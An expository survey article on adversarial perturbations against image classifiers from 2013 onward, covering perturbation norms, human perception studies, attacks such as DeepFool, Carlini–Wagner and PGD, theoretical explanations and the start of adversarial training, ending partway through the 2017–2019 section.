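# How large adversarial perturbations must be to fool neural networks, and how robustness research has measured the change, 2013 to 2026

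## What adversarial perturbations are, how their size is measured and when people see them

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, chosen by an attacker, that makes a machine-learning model answer wrongly. The input is usually a photograph, and the model is usually an image classifier, which labels pictures as, for example, "panda" or "stop sign". Researchers have studied these changes since 2013, when the ones that worked were too slight for a person to notice. An attacker can fool some later networks only with changes that anyone can see. The extent and cause of this shift depend on how researchers define a perturbation's size, how they search for the smallest one that works, and how well the measured size predicts what people notice.

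*On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) defines an adversarial example by three conditions: the classifier labels the original image x correctly, it labels the altered image x′ incorrectly, and the distance between x and x′ stays within a threshold. The altered image x′ is the adversarial example, and the difference δ = x′ − x is the perturbation. Most of the difficulty in applying this definition is deciding how to measure distance.

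### Pixels, loss and gradient

A computer stores a colour image as a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). In an 8-bit image, each number is a whole-number level from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide by 255, so that values run from 0 to 1, and write small changes as multiples of 1/255, which is one level. A neural-network classifier passes this list through layers of adjustable weights to produce a score for every possible label, and its answer is the label with the highest score. A loss function measures the classifier's error as one number, which is low when the network gives the correct label a high probability. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of that probability.

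An attack keeps the network's weights fixed and changes the pixels to raise the loss, which training lowered by adjusting the weights. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, g, gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value increases. For a small perturbation δ, the loss rises by roughly g·δ, the sum of every change multiplied by its entry in g. If no value may change by more than ε, the best single step moves every value by exactly ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative, and the loss rises by about ε times the sum of the absolute entries of g. If the limit applies to the Euclidean length of δ instead, the best step points along g. One step is rarely enough because the loss is not linear in the pixel values. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes a step that raises the loss, returns the perturbation to the permitted range if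 it has moved outside, and repeats.

A perturbation's direction matters far more than its size. In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) attacked detectors that separate AI-generated images from real photographs. Their perturbations cut a standard score for this task by 64.8% to 86.8%, depending on the size allowed, while random noise within the same limits cut it by only 9.8% to 15.9%.

A white-box attack uses the target's weights and gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on one model and uses it on another whose weights are unknown. Success depends on how similar the models are. In the *RAID* experiments at 16/255, perturbations computed on detectors built around CLIP, a pretrained image-and-text model, lowered the scores of other CLIP-based detectors by at least 77.6%, but lowered those of two convolutional detectors by at most 5.5%. When Eddoubi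 and colleagues attacked six detectors at once and tried the result on a seventh, the drop ranged from 54.7% to 97.6%. Transfer attacks test what an outsider can do to a deployed system, but a network that resists one may still be fooled by a white-box attack with a much smaller perturbation.

### L2 size, L-infinity size and the effect of resolution

Most papers measure a perturbation's size by its L2 or L-infinity norm. The L2 size is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²), where d is the number of pixel values. The L-infinity size is the largest change to any single pixel value. A less common measure, L0, counts the pixels altered. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) attributes the early use of L-infinity to the limits of digital measurement, since a device that records whole levels does not register changes smaller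 than a level. It calls the choice reasonable but arbitrary, because the number of changed pixels also affects what a person notices.

If every pixel value changes by the same amount a, the L-infinity size is a and the L2 size is a√d, where d is the number of values. A 32×32 colour image has 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 values, with square root 55.4, so changing each value by 8/255 gives an L2 size of 1.74. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values, with square root 388, so the same change gives an L2 size of 12.2.

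| Change at every pixel value | L2 size at 32×32 | L2 size at 224×224 | L2 size at 299×299 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.22 | 1.52 | 2.03 |
| 4/255 | 0.87 | 6.09 | 8.12 |
| 8/255 | 1.74 | 12.2 | 16.2 |
| 16/255 | 3.48 | 24.3 | 32.5 |
| 32/255 | 6.96 | 48.7 | 65.0 |

An L2 size of 1 is therefore hard to interpret without the image's dimensions. Spread evenly, it amounts to 4.6 levels per value on the small image and two-thirds of one level on the 224×224 image. Dividing the L2 size by √d gives the root-mean-square change and removes this effect. L2 and L-infinity are still not interchangeable, because an L2 limit allows concentrated changes that an L-infinity limit forbids. For example, turning a single pixel from black to white has an L2 size of 1.73 at any resolution and an L-infinity size of 1, the maximum.

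### Fixed budgets and smallest perturbations

In a fixed-budget test, researchers choose a budget ε, the largest perturbation the attack may use, and attack every test image within it. The share of images that the network still classifies correctly is its robust accuracy. A minimum-norm attack instead searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer for each image. Both approaches describe the same quantity, the size r of the smallest successful perturbation for an image, with r = 0 if the network is wrong from the start. Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of images whose r exceeds ε. Plotting robust accuracy against the budget gives the robustness curve, and the budget at which the curve falls to one half is the median r. Some later studies summarize the curve by the area under it.

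Neither kind of test is certain to find the smallest perturbation that fools a network. If one attack fails within a budget, another may still succeed. Measured robust accuracy and the measured smallest perturbation are therefore both upper bounds on the true values, and a weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is.

The choice of budget also determines what a comparison can show. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, tested networks trained without any defence at several L-infinity budgets. At 8/255, a network for 32×32 images in ten categories and a network for 224×224 photographs of 200 bird species both had 0.00% accuracy. At 1/255, the small-image network's accuracy fell from 91.67% to 39.15%, and the bird network's fell from 73.72% to 0.15%. One likely reason for the difference is resolution,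 since the same change to every value has seven times the L2 size on the larger image. Another is that the bird categories are finer.

### Detection, content and label

"Perceptible" can mean three things, which the literature often fails to distinguish. A perturbation is visible if people can detect that something has altered the image, whatever they take the image to show. People may also recognise content in the perturbation, such as a limb or an animal's face. A perturbation is label-changing if it makes people give the image a different label, or none.

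A perturbation can have recognizable content and still be hard to see. In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation*, Shah, Jain and colleagues (2019) attacked networks that locate a person's joints, using perturbations that were each applied to every photograph. When stretched to the full brightness range, most of these perturbations consisted of ghostly arms and legs. Before stretching, they had an L-infinity size of 8/255, near the limit of what people notice. Heavy random noise, by contrast, is plainly visible but has no content.

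Whether people can still recognize an altered handwritten digit can depend more on which pixels change than on how many. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) reports a study in which 349 people named about 90% of the digits correctly when the attack had altered up to 14.29% of the pixels, and 71% when it had altered more. Sharif and colleagues altered only about 4% of the pixels, but chose them to mislead people as well as the network, and people then named the digit correctly 3% of the time.

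When a study asks people to label pictures, someone guessing among ten labels will be right one time in ten, so *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) adds a "cannot tell" button to its test. It also enlarges every picture to the same size on screen, because magnification affects what people can make out.

### What people detect, and at what size

Redgrave and Czajka asked 330 people, recruited online, to judge 50 bird photographs each, one at a time, as perturbed or not. The photographs showed ten birds, each in a clean version and at L-infinity budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. People almost always missed the perturbations at 1/255, but detected most of those at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255. It probably helped that the instructions showed them what to look for, with an image perturbed at 8/255 next to a clean one, and that each bird appeared five times, which allowed comparison from memory.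 Because there were four perturbed images for every clean one, a habit of answering "perturbed" would also raise the score, but it could not produce the steep rise in detection between 1/255 and 8/255.

In the extended version of the pose-estimation paper, Shah and colleagues report showing 36 people 31 pairs of images, with the original on the left and the perturbed image on the right. People rated each pair 1 if they saw no difference, 2 if they saw a difference that was not annoying, and 3 if the difference was annoying. The mean rating was 1.14 at a perturbation size of 1/255, 1.15 at 2/255, 1.44 at 4/255, 1.96 at 8/255, 2.54 at 16/255 and 2.86 at 32/255. People often noticed the perturbations at 8/255, since a mean of 1.96 implies that between 48% and 96% of the ratings were 2 or 3. At 4/255, the range is 22% to 44%.

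A test on portraits found lower detection rates. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), volunteers tried to identify the perturbed image among photographs of faces. They did no better than chance at 4/255 and were right 60.8% of the time at 8/255, which the paper treats as roughly the detection threshold.

In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) showed 50 participants two images for a tenth of a second each, with a short grey gap between them, and asked whether the two were identical. At an L2 perturbation size of ε = 1, accuracy was 51%, with chance at 50%. On a 224×224 image, the resolution that the paper's conversions imply, this size averages less than one brightness level per value, far below anything in the portrait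 test. Participants were paying attention, since they answered correctly 97.4% of the time when the images were of different scenes. The perturbations targeted recorded neurons in a monkey's visual cortex, so the result concerns the visibility of very small changes and does not show whether they would fool a classifier.

Viewing time, the presence of a reference image and the form of the question all affect these figures. People miss changes in a brief glimpse that they would notice in a longer look. A yes-or-no answer depends on how willing someone is to say yes, a bias that a forced choice between two pictures largely removes. The examples shown before the bird test may explain part of the gap between birds and portraits at 8/255, and differences in the attack and the picture may explain more of it. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) explains that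 the same change is easier to notice on a flat area than on a textured one, and that the eye is more sensitive to shifts in red and green than in blue.

The choice of attack can greatly affect how visible a perturbation is, even at the same budget. In one test in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), people sorted single images into "perturbed" and "clean", knowing that some were perturbed. They flagged 27.4% of one attack's images at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255, well under the rates for the birds. Another test gave ten people 40 images from four attacks, all at 16/255, and asked for the 20 most perturbed. They chose 84% of the images from one attack and about 30% from each of two others. Because every participant had to choose half the images, these figures rank the attacks but do not estimate how often people would notice the perturbations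 unprompted.

Most such studies are small. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, reviewed human tests of attacks that recolour or otherwise edit an image without a norm limit, and found that the tests typically omit basics such as attention checks and an advance calculation of how many participants they need. Their own criterion measures whether people notice changes separately from how they label images. An attack counts as imperceptible only if people's average rating of how modified its images look lies within a set tolerance of their rating for untouched images. In their test with 346 participants, all six attacks failed. The earlier *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) reported results more favourable to attacks of this type. People shown an altered image beside its original picked the altered one as more realistic 47.6% of the time for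 one attack and 43.3% for another, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is weaker evidence than the *SCOOTER* criterion requires, because failing to find a clear difference does not show that any difference must be small.

### Why no computed measure establishes invisibility

Attack papers usually report a norm and rarely run human tests. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tested whether any norm matches human perception. They gave 68 people a photograph and a control that strengthened a perturbation step by step, and asked them to stop when the change became just noticeable. After attention checks, 42 participants remained. If a norm matched perception, people would stop at the same norm for every pattern of change. One comparison was between a PGD perturbation and a pattern that moved every value by the same amount, up if the value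 was below 128 and down otherwise. For a photograph of a macaw at 299×299, people noticed the PGD perturbation at about a quarter of the L2 size. The median stopping point was 1,049 for PGD and 4,402 for the other pattern on the 0–255 scale, which is a root-mean-square change per value of about 2 levels and 8.5 levels.

Another comparison rules out every pixel norm. Sen and colleagues changed 288 red values in a picture of a cat, either scattered at random or grouped around the eyes. All these norms give the two patterns the same size at the same strength, but the median stopping points were 62 levels for the scattered changes and 37 for those around the eyes.

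Norms can also be large for changes that people barely notice. Sharif and colleagues cite slightly rotated or shifted 32×32 images that look like their originals but are at least 15.83 away in L2 distance, nine times the distance produced by changing every pixel value by 8/255. So a small norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike.

Two other measures try to come closer to human judgement. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images and multiplies three terms:

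SSIM = [(2μμ′ + C₁) / (μ² + μ′² + C₁)] × [(2σσ′ + C₂) / (σ² + σ′² + C₂)] × [(s + C₃) / (σσ′ + C₃)]

Here μ and μ′ are the mean brightnesses of the windows, σ and σ′ are their standard deviations, s is the covariance between them, and the C terms are small constants that prevent division by zero. The factors compare brightness, contrast and local structure. Identical images score 1.

Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares the activations (numerical outputs) that two images produce in the layers of the same neural network. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi describe the calculation in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020). It rescales the activations at each position in each layer to length one, then weights each layer so that large layers do not dominate small ones. LPIPS is the Euclidean distance between the two resulting lists of numbers, so identical images score 0. The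 original version also weights the activations to fit a collection of human judgements.

On the *RAID* images, measured distortion grew with the perturbation budget. Average LPIPS rose from 0.09 at 8/255 to 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255, while SSIM fell from 0.85 to 0.63 and 0.47. But at 8/255 the standard deviation of LPIPS was 0.07, nearly as large as the average, so images perturbed with the same budget differed widely in measured distortion. Eddoubi and colleagues decline to call even the smallest of these perturbations imperceptible, because neither measure has a threshold at which changes become visible to people.

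Studies disagree on how well these measures track perception. Laidlaw and colleagues showed people pairs of images, one second each, and asked whether they were the same. Participants called identical pairs different only 4.1% of the time. Across seven kinds of attack, each at three strengths, LPIPS correlated at 0.94 with the share of pairs that people called different, and did better than L2. Sen and colleagues rejected both SSIM and the distance between activations in a network's last hidden layer. For the macaw, the median of that last-layer distance at the stopping point was 1.8 for scattered red changes and 13.6 for PGD. The two results are compatible because LPIPS draws on many layers, while Sen and colleagues used one, and because a correlation between averages can be high even when individual images stray far from the trend. LPIPS is therefore reasonable for ranking attacks by visibility,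 but unreliable for certifying that a given image will pass unnoticed.

LPIPS has a further weakness as a certificate because it is the output of a neural network, and adversarial perturbations exploit neural networks. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) investigates whether perturbations too faint to notice can change which images such a measure scores as similar.

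## 2013 to 2017: perturbations too small to see

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed that accurate image classifiers misclassified images after changes too small for people to see. Over the next four years, researchers found better ways to compute such changes and reported smaller ones even for the same networks. Most of this work used three collections of labelled images: MNIST, with 28×28 greyscale images of handwritten digits; CIFAR-10, with 32×32 colour photographs in ten categories; and ImageNet, with larger photographs in 1,000 categories.

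### The first attack

Szegedy and colleagues wanted the smallest perturbation r that makes a network give an image x a chosen wrong label t. A direct search is hard because the label gives no hint of which way to move until it changes. They therefore minimized a sum of two terms, keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1:

c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, t)

The first term grows with the size of the perturbation, the second falls as the network gives t a higher probability, and the constant c sets the balance between them. For each c, they solved the problem with L-BFGS, a general optimization algorithm that estimates curvature from successive gradients. They searched over c for the smallest perturbation that still produced the label t.

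"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) reported the size of a perturbation as the root-mean-square change per pixel value. For AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, the average was 0.0065, or 1.7 levels out of 255. On MNIST, the averages for different classifiers ran from 0.058 to 0.14, or 15 to 36 levels, so digits needed much larger changes than photographs. Random noise was far less effective. Noise with a standard deviation of 1, the whole brightness range, made the digits hard for people to read, yet a network still classified about half of them correctly. Many perturbations computed for one network also fooled others with a different design or different training images.

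### The fast gradient sign method

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) replaced the slow L-BFGS search with the best single step under an L-infinity limit of ε, x′ = x + ε·sign(g), where g is the gradient of the loss.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" changed each MNIST pixel by up to ε = 0.25, or 64 brightness levels. A simple linear classifier then got 99.9% of the digits wrong, and a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, got 89.4% wrong with an average confidence of 97.6%. The paper justified the large ε on the grounds that an MNIST pixel records little more than ink or no ink, and that people can still read the altered digits. On CIFAR-10, ε = 0.1 produced an error rate of 87.15%, but the images had been rescaled first, so this 0.1 is not a tenth of the brightness range. For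 a photograph from ImageNet, ε = 0.007 was enough to change the answer of GoogLeNet, a network from 2014. That corresponds to one 8-bit level after the network's conversion of pixel values.

The method is fast but less precise. Goodfellow and colleagues chose these values of ε in advance, so the values do not measure the smallest perturbation that works.

### DeepFool

In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) returned to the smallest perturbation that changes the label and found a quick way to approximate it. They start with a two-label classifier that has a linear score f(x) = w·x + b and gives one label when f is positive and the other when it is negative. The boundary is the flat surface where f = 0. Its distance from x is |f(x)|/‖w‖, and the shortest perturbation that reaches it is −f(x)w/‖w‖².

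A neural network's boundary is curved, so DeepFool works in steps. It replaces the network near the current image with a linear approximation, moves the image to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. When there are many labels, it computes the distance to the approximate boundary with each other label and moves toward the nearest one. Finally, it lengthens the perturbation by 2% to push the image across the boundary. DeepFool usually takes fewer than three steps.

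Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran three attacks on the same trained networks. The table gives the average L2 size of each attack's perturbation as a percentage of the image's L2 length.

| Network | Images | Fast gradient sign | L-BFGS | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 100% | 25% | 20% |
| Fully connected | MNIST | 39% | 12% | 11% |
| Network in Network | CIFAR-10 | 12% | 2.4% | 2.3% |
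| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 13% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| CaffeNet | ImageNet | 3.5% | – | 0.27% |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 4.7% | – | 0.19% |

On GoogLeNet, DeepFool's perturbations were smaller than the gradient sign method's by a factor of 25 in L2 size. Part of that gap comes from how the attacks were compared. The gradient sign method limits L-infinity size, so an L2 measure puts it at a disadvantage. The researchers also gave it one ε for all images, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of them. When they compared the two attacks by L-infinity size on MNIST and CIFAR-10, DeepFool's perturbations were still smaller, by a factor of 1.9 to 3. DeepFool's perturbations were only modestly smaller than those of L-BFGS, but it was much faster, taking about one second per image on Network in Network, compared with more than 50 for L-BFGS.

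A weak attack can also rank networks' robustness in the wrong order. GoogLeNet looks harder to fool than CaffeNet when measured with the gradient sign method, but easier when measured with DeepFool. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained Network in Network further on gradient-sign examples and tracked its robustness with both attacks. The gradient sign results overstated the benefit of the extra training and did not show an initial loss of robustness.

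### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, kept Szegedy and colleagues' two-term problem but changed nearly everything about how to solve it. They designed the attack to test defensive distillation, an early defence, which it broke. Their L2 version minimizes

‖δ‖² + c·f(x + δ), with f(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ)

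Z stands for the network's raw scores, before it converts them to probabilities. With κ = 0, f measures how far the target label t's score is below the highest score among the other labels, and it reaches zero when the two scores are equal. Raising t's score further doesn't reduce f, so the optimizer then works only on shrinking the perturbation.

Cross-entropy lacks this property. Its gradient also varies too much during the search, because a confident network's probabilities barely respond to small changes in the image. Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about one millionth at the clean image and one half at the nearest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large by the end, when the cross-entropy term outweighs the term that keeps the perturbation small. In their MNIST comparison, cross-entropy gave perturbations about a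 quarter larger than the new function.

The attack writes each pixel value as ½(tanh w + 1), which is always between 0 and 1, so the optimizer can vary w freely and still produce a valid image. It tries 20 values of c by binary search, with up to 10,000 optimization steps for each, and can restart from several points near the original image. Finally, it rounds the pixel values to whole brightness levels. If the rounded image no longer fools the network, the attack changes one value at a time to fix this.

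The L-infinity size of a perturbation depends only on its largest entry, so minimizing it directly tends to shrink one large entry while another grows. Carlini and Wagner instead penalized every entry above a threshold and lowered the threshold by 10% after each success.

The next table compares attacks on the same networks. The ImageNet network is Inception v3, which takes 299×299 images. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, the Carlini–Wagner and gradient figures are for the wrong label that was easiest to reach.

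| Images | L2 size: DeepFool | L2 size: Carlini–Wagner | L-infinity size, in levels: fast gradient sign | L-infinity size, in levels: iterated gradient sign | L-infinity size, in levels: Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.11 | 1.36 | 56 | 36 | 33 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| ImageNet | 0.91 | 0.32 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

DeepFool had improved on earlier attacks, and a year later Carlini and Wagner found L2 perturbations 1.6 to 5 times smaller than DeepFool's. On CIFAR-10, however, iterated gradient sign, which takes many small steps instead of one, found slightly smaller L-infinity perturbations than theirs. The CIFAR-10 averages are slightly low because the network misclassified about 20% of the images before any perturbation, and those count as zero.

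The type of image mattered as much as the attack. The Carlini–Wagner L2 figures amount to a root-mean-square change of 12 levels per value on MNIST, 0.8 on CIFAR-10 and 0.16 on ImageNet. Changing one value in forty by one level would produce the ImageNet figure. On ImageNet, shifting values by one level was typically enough to cause some wrong answer, but a randomly chosen target label needed an average of 1.5 levels and the least likely label about 2.6. These averages don't fully support Carlini and Wagner's claim that they could give an ImageNet photograph any label they wanted by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel. All of these changes are well below what people detected in the tests described earlier.

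### The linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues also tried to explain why such small changes work. A linear classifier multiplies each of d pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. If every weight has magnitude m, a perturbation that raises each value with a positive weight by ε and lowers each value with a negative weight by ε increases the score by εmd. If random noise instead moves each value up or down by ε with equal chance, its effects mostly cancel, and the change in score has a standard deviation of εm√d.

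The aligned perturbation therefore moves the score √d times as far as noise typically does. For a 224×224 colour image, d is 150,528 and √d is about 388. With ε = 1/255 and m = 1, the aligned perturbation changes the score by about 590, while noise typically changes it by about 1.5. Noise would have to change each value by about 388 levels to match an aligned change of one level, but an 8-bit image has only 256 levels.

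Designers build nonlinear networks largely from linear pieces because these are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues moved one MNIST image along the gradient-sign direction and found that a maxout network's scores changed linearly over long stretches. Carlini and Wagner checked 1,000 test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that the target class's score had a correlation above 0.9 with distance along the straight line from the original image to the adversarial example.

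The linear account could also explain transfer. If networks trained on the same task learn similar weights, a perturbation aligned with one network's weights is roughly aligned with the others'. When a maxout network and a linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial digit, they gave it the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that adversarial examples sit in rare pockets scattered densely through the space of images, like the rational numbers among the reals. This would explain why ordinary test images seldom fall in the pockets, but not why different networks would have the same ones.

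Two later tests limited the claim that networks behave linearly. In *Foveation-Based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015) fed perturbations to ImageNet networks without the photograph. A perturbation changes a linear classifier's score by the same amount with or without the photograph, but in these networks the two changes were unrelated. The networks behaved linearly only close to the photograph. The perturbation also depended on the picture's content, keeping nearly all its effect when confined to the object but losing much of it when confined to the background.

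*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) divides straight paths through image space into the exact segments on which a network is linear. The gradient-sign direction crosses more segments than a random direction, and the paper argues that this refutes the main assumption of the linear explanation. However, a network's output can bend slightly at many points along a path and still rise at a nearly constant rate, as Carlini and Wagner's correlations suggest it does. Linearity therefore still works as an approximation along the path of an attack.

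### Boundary tilting

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) objected to the role of dimension in the argument. As the number of pixels grows, the effect of an aligned perturbation grows, but the score of the unperturbed image grows in proportion. To test this, they trained linear classifiers to tell 3s from 7s at 28×28 pixels and again after enlarging the digits to 200×200. Misleading the classifier on 99% of the digits took a perturbation with an L2 norm of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones, which is a root-mean-square change per pixel of 0.16 and 0.155 respectively.

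They also constructed two classes of image for which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. In both, the left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learns to ignore the left half, so its answer changes only when the right half is turned grey and then the other colour, which people would also see as a change of class.

This objection does not affect the 388-fold advantage over noise, because that figure compares two perturbations of the same image. However, the linear argument does not determine how large the aligned perturbation must be, since that depends on how far the image's score is from the boundary.

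Tanay and Griffin explain that distance by the tilt of the classifier's boundary. Real images fill only a thin region of the space of possible images and barely vary in some directions. A boundary that tilts along one of those directions can pass very close to every image and still separate the classes perfectly. They measured the tilt as the angle between the classifier's weights and those of a simple classifier that assigns each image to the class whose average image is nearer. In their experiments with linear classifiers, a stronger penalty on large weights reduced the tilt and made the classifier harder to fool. The tilt explains why fooling two classifiers with similar accuracy can take perturbations of very different sizes. Their mathematics covers only linear classifiers, so extending the explanation to deep networks is a conjecture.

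### High-dimensional geometry

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, asked whether a network could be almost perfectly accurate and still have an error close to every input. They trained networks to classify which of two spheres a point lies on, a task in which the correct answer is always known. The spheres were in 500 dimensions and had radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million points, a network with two hidden layers made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. PGD still found errors when each altered point was kept on its own sphere so that its correct label never changed. The average distance from a point on the inner sphere to an error was 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

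They also proved that if any classifier for this task gets a share p of the inner sphere right, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution. At an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, this limit is 2.33/22.4, or 0.10. Doubling it requires an error rate below two in a million, and an error rate of one in ten million raises it only to 0.23. The limit is small because, in high dimensions, nearly all of a sphere lies close to any region that is not vanishingly small, so even rare errors are close to most points. The attack found no errors when the researchers trained the network in fewer than 100 dimensions.

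Adversarial examples can be avoided on the spheres task, since a simpler network with quadratic units solved it perfectly when it had enough data. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a different method that produces a nearly perfect robust classifier for the same task from a modest amount of data. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) argues more generally that if a class of images spreads widely enough through the space, almost every member lies near the class boundary, whatever the boundary's shape.

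Real images do not seem to spread that way. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank high-resolution photographs to several smaller sizes and found that each class occupies an exponentially smaller share of the space as resolution rises, which weakens the general guarantee. Yet higher resolution made adversarial examples easier to construct across many kinds of network, a result that Tanay and Griffin's work with enlarged digits had given no reason to expect. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is geometry combined with the distribution of real images or the design of the networks. Another possible cause is that networks rely on faint patterns that really do predict the label, an explanation that the essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* presents alongside the spheres result.

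### What the period knew about visibility

The perturbations were too small to see in photographs but often visible in images of digits. Carlini and Wagner judged by eye that none of their L2 or L-infinity perturbed images on CIFAR-10 were distinguishable from the originals, while a few on MNIST were. The gradient sign tests on MNIST changed every pixel by 64 levels, which is plainly visible.

The digit-naming test described earlier, from *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, used an attack that turned selected pixels of a digit to full brightness. It changed 32 of the 784 pixels on average and produced the chosen wrong label 97.1% of the time. The 349 participants judged whether each image showed a digit and, if so, which one. They named unaltered digits correctly 95.3% of the time, slightly more often than the 90% for moderately altered ones. The test shows that the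 perturbations rarely changed the label people gave. It does not establish the paper's conclusion that people could not perceive the perturbations, because bright specks on a black background are easy to see and nobody asked participants whether they noticed anything.

Luo and colleagues judged where perturbations become visible by looking through a few hundred ImageNet examples themselves. They put the threshold at about 15 levels for the gradient sign method. L-BFGS perturbations became slightly visible when the average change per pixel passed 15 levels, but by then the largest change could be about 100. L-BFGS concentrates its changes on the object, whereas the gradient sign method spreads them evenly, so perturbations of the same L-infinity size can differ considerably in visibility.

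Within these limits, the three networks that Luo and colleagues tested still ranked the correct label among their top five guesses for 10% to 20% of images. They concluded that not every image has an imperceptible adversarial perturbation. Stronger attacks later weakened that conclusion. The Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on all 1,000 of its ImageNet photographs with changes of about one level, although it only had to change the top guess. The threshold of 15 also looks too high, because in the later test with bird photographs, people who knew what to look for detected most perturbations at 4 levels.

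### Where 8/255 and 16/255 came from

Early choices of budget varied with the images. Goodfellow and colleagues justified their MNIST budget on the grounds that people could still read the digits, and their ImageNet budget on the grounds that one level is the smallest change the file can record. Later ImageNet experiments by Kurakin and colleagues used budgets from 2 to 32 levels. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), the gradient sign method produced error rates of 63% to 69% across that range. Since a sixteen-fold increase in the budget made almost no difference, the results were no basis for preferring one value.

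The budgets that became standard, 8/255 and 16/255, come from the middle of this range. Researchers working on adversarial training began using 8/255 for CIFAR-10 in 2017, and *Adversarial Robustness Assessment* (2019) listed 8 as the default for three gradient attacks. None of these choices was based on a controlled test of what people see. Luo and colleagues' rough threshold implies that 8/255 is invisible and 16/255 just visible, but later tests found that people often notice both.

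Both budgets are also much larger than an attacker needed. The Carlini–Wagner attack fooled an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with an average perturbation of 2.3 levels and an ImageNet network with one level. Ordinary networks score close to zero against a strong attack at 8/255, so a test at that budget cannot be used to compare them. The test became informative once researchers had trained networks that kept some of their accuracy at that budget.

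## 2017 to 2019: adversarial training and perturbations with visible content

In 2017, researchers used adversarial training to produce CIFAR-10 networks that still classified nearly half of the test images correctly under a strong attack at 8/255. Adversarial training attacks each image during training and teaches the network to give the attacked version its original label. Fooling such a network takes larger changes, which often look like parts of another digit or animal when the perturbation budget is large.

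### The min-max objective and the PGD loop

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L(θ, x, y) small over images x with labels y. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) instead minimized the loss that remains after the worst permitted perturbation:

min over θ of E[ max over δ, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

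E stands for the average over images. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the change within the budget that raises the loss most. In the outer minimum, the trainer chooses weights that keep this loss low. If the loss is low enough at the true maximum, no perturbation within the budget can fool the network on that image.

Computing the inner maximum exactly is impractical for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with PGD. Training on one image works as follows:

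1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values at the current image.
3. Move every value by a step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a value is now more than ε from its original, bring it back to the edge of the permitted range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.
6. Adjust the network's weights to lower the loss on the final image, using the original label y.

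For CIFAR-10, the attack had a budget of 8 brightness levels and took seven steps of 2 levels. For MNIST, it had a budget of 0.3 of the brightness range, or about 77 levels, and took 40 steps of 0.01.

Step 6 treats the perturbation as fixed, although the worst perturbation changes whenever the weights do. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the loss is smooth and the perturbation is its true and only maximum, because the gradient of the loss at that point is then also the gradient of the maximized loss. Neither condition holds exactly for these networks, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

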